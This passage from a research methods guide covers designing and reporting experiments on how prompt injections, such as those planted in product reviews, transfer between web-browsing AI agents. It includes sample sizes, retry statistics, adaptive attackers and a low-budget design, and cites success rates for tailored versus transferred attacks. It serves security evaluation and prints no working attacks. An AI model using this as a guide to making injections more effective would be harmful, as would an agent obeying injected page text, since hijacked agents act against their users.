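Eight agents give 64 values of γ, too many to interpret one by one. The statistical model can replace them with three main effects, which measure how much the odds of success rise when the source and target share an underlying model, a page representation or a way of clicking. If sharing the underlying model multiplies the odds by six and sharing the representation multiplies them by 1.2, an attacker has much more reason to match the underlying model than the representation.

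Detecting the interaction can require more data than a simple comparison. If each set of injections works 10 percentage points better on its own agent, you need about 75 independent injections from each source. Running each one on both agents takes 300 runs, about the same as before. If only one set has this advantage and the other does equally well on both agents, you need about 300 injections from each source, or 1,200 runs.

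Very low success rates are also a problem, because if no injection works on a target, the results can't show whether the source matters there. Researchers should therefore run a pilot to find goals with success rates well away from 0% and 100%. The same goals have to suit every source-target pair, since results for different agents wouldn't be comparable if the goals differed.

The researchers should also name their main comparison before seeing the results. Eight agents give 56 ordered pairs of different source and target agents. Even if no pair truly differed from expectation, about three would look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons made, not just the ones a researcher chooses to report.

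### Several attempts

A single review can reach many shoppers' agents, so an attacker often gets more than one chance. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts.

If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80% because some goals were much harder than others. The researcher therefore has to calculate success over several attempts for each injection and then average the results, rather than calculate it from the average ASR.

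If an injection worked c times in n runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For an injection that worked twice in six runs, the estimate for three tries is 1 − 4/20, or 80%.

Two attacks with the same single-try ASR can differ widely in how often they succeed at least once over several tries. Hofer and colleagues tested injections written for one task and injections meant for many tasks against GPT-5. Each kind worked in just under 5% of runs. But over four rounds of writing and testing, the general injections succeeded at least once on 30% of task pairs, compared with about 14% for the specific ones. Each round used a newly written injection, so the result does not show what would happen if an attacker repeated the same text. Studies should report retries of the same injection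 separately from tries with new ones, and allow the same number of tries on the source and the target.

Repeating runs also reduces random variation, but inefficiently. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from repeating the same configuration. If about half of the variation in the earlier paired comparison came from this kind of noise, then by Miller's formula, running each injection three times on each agent would reduce the number of injections needed from about 150 to 100 but double the number of runs from 300 to 600. A limited budget is usually better spent on new injections and tasks.

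The share of noise varies between tasks and models. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely repeated answers to the same question agreed on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. At those two values, six runs of one case give only as much information as 2.4 and 1.2 independent cases, respectively. A pilot with a few repeats on every agent would show where extra runs are worthwhile.

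### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Frozen injections are right for measuring transfer, but they can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent can resist nearly all attacks made for other agents and still be easy to hijack with attacks written for it. The strongest existing attack that CAISI tried on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time. Attacks written specifically for that model worked 81% of the time, on tasks the attackers had not used in developing them.

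The direct attacks in the grid already include this adaptive attacker. A further test could give the attacker a few queries on the target, perhaps 20, starting either from a transferred injection or from scratch. If the attacker succeeds in fewer queries when starting from the transferred injection, that injection is useful even if it fails at first. This test would be closer to an attack on a commercial browser, where a criminal can test a few versions but perhaps not thousands.

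Frozen attack sets also go out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that evaluations have to keep changing because attackers adapt to new targets and defences. Researchers can keep an old set to track progress, but they need new attacks to judge a new agent's security.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a transfer result:

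- the exact model and framework versions, reasoning settings, temperature, window size and test dates
- the page representation, with an example of the model's full input
- the source of each injection, the number of queries behind it, and the rule for keeping it
- the number of sites, tasks, injections and repeats, and which of them the search had already used
- delivery and legibility rates for every agent
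- results for ordinary tasks and for the harmless text
- the definition of success and the method of checking it
- the full source-by-target table, including fresh runs on the source, with margins of error that allow for clusters
- success on one try and on several
- the number of failed or excluded runs, with reasons

The most useful addition is a file with the result of every injection on every agent. The file can identify the injections by number, so researchers can publish it without releasing working attacks. Others could then calculate transfer rates, lift and odds ratios.

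### A smaller experiment

A group with less money can run the same model in two agents, one that reads the accessibility tree and one that sees a screenshot with numbered boxes. Both agents click by element number, so only the page representation differs.

The attacker develops 30 injections against each of the two agents, and each injection runs on five of 30 new tasks. That gives 150 cases per source agent, or 300 in all. Running every case on both agents takes 600 runs, and repeating each case on its source agent adds 300. Running every task on both agents, once without an injection and once with harmless text, adds another 120. The total is 1,020 runs, plus a few in which the user openly requests the attacker's goal.

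With a design effect of 1.8, 150 cases are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, slightly more than the 75 needed to detect a 10-point advantage for each set of injections on the agent it was made for. The experiment would miss smaller effects, and its result would apply to only one model. It would still show whether injections transfer poorly because the other agent is harder to hijack or because they work only in the representation they were made for.

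If even the search is too expensive, the researchers can write the injections by hand and run the same texts on both agents. About 280 cases, or 560 runs, would be enough to detect the difference between 30% and 20% in the earlier example. This version can't measure the source-by-target interaction, because the injections have no source agent, but it shows how many of the texts work in both representations.
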